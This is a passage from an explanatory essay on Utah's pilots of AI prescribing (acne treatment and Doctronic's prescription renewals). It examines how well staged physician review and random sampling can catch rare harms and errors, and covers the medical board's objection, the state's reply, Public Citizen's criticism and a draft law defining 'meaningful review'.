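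Following up with patients would help, but improvement after treatment isn't necessarily caused by the treatment. People tend to seek help when their skin is at its worst, so many would improve anyway. To measure the effect, the pilot would need a fair comparison. For instance, when two approved treatments suited a patient equally well, the AI could choose between them at random and ask about the results later.

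The pilot is also too small to rule out rare harm. If none of the first 100 patients had a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If a treatment seriously harmed one patient in a thousand, the chance of seeing no case among 600 patients would be 55%, even with perfect follow-up.

Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, raises the same issue. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes how physicians check the first 250 renewals for each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10% of the rest. If all 250 are correct, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If the next 1,000 renewals include ten errors, the sample has a 35% chance of missing all of them. Random sampling does give an unbiased estimate of how often physicians disagree with the AI.

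The state's medical board recommended suspending that pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill, and called each such agreement "a controlled test" of safety and governance. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that reported incidents ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk when judged against supervising clinicians' decisions. This comparison can show where the AI departs from clinicians, but not where the clinicians' own decisions cause harm.

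The advocacy group Public Citizen objects that staged pilots turn human review from a continuous safeguard into an occasional one. It also points out that a prescription renewal may depend on whether side effects have appeared or the patient has started another medicine. If the AI does not ask about these changes, neither it nor a physician who reviews only what it recorded has the necessary information.

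Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft state law, published on 24 November, that would define "meaningful review". A licensed provider would have to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reached the patient. The acne pilot's first stage appears to meet this definition, but its later stages do not, because their reviews happen after the output has reached the patient. Physicians could still use those later reviews to find out how patients were doing, which approval in advance cannot show, as well as to check whether the prescription looked right.
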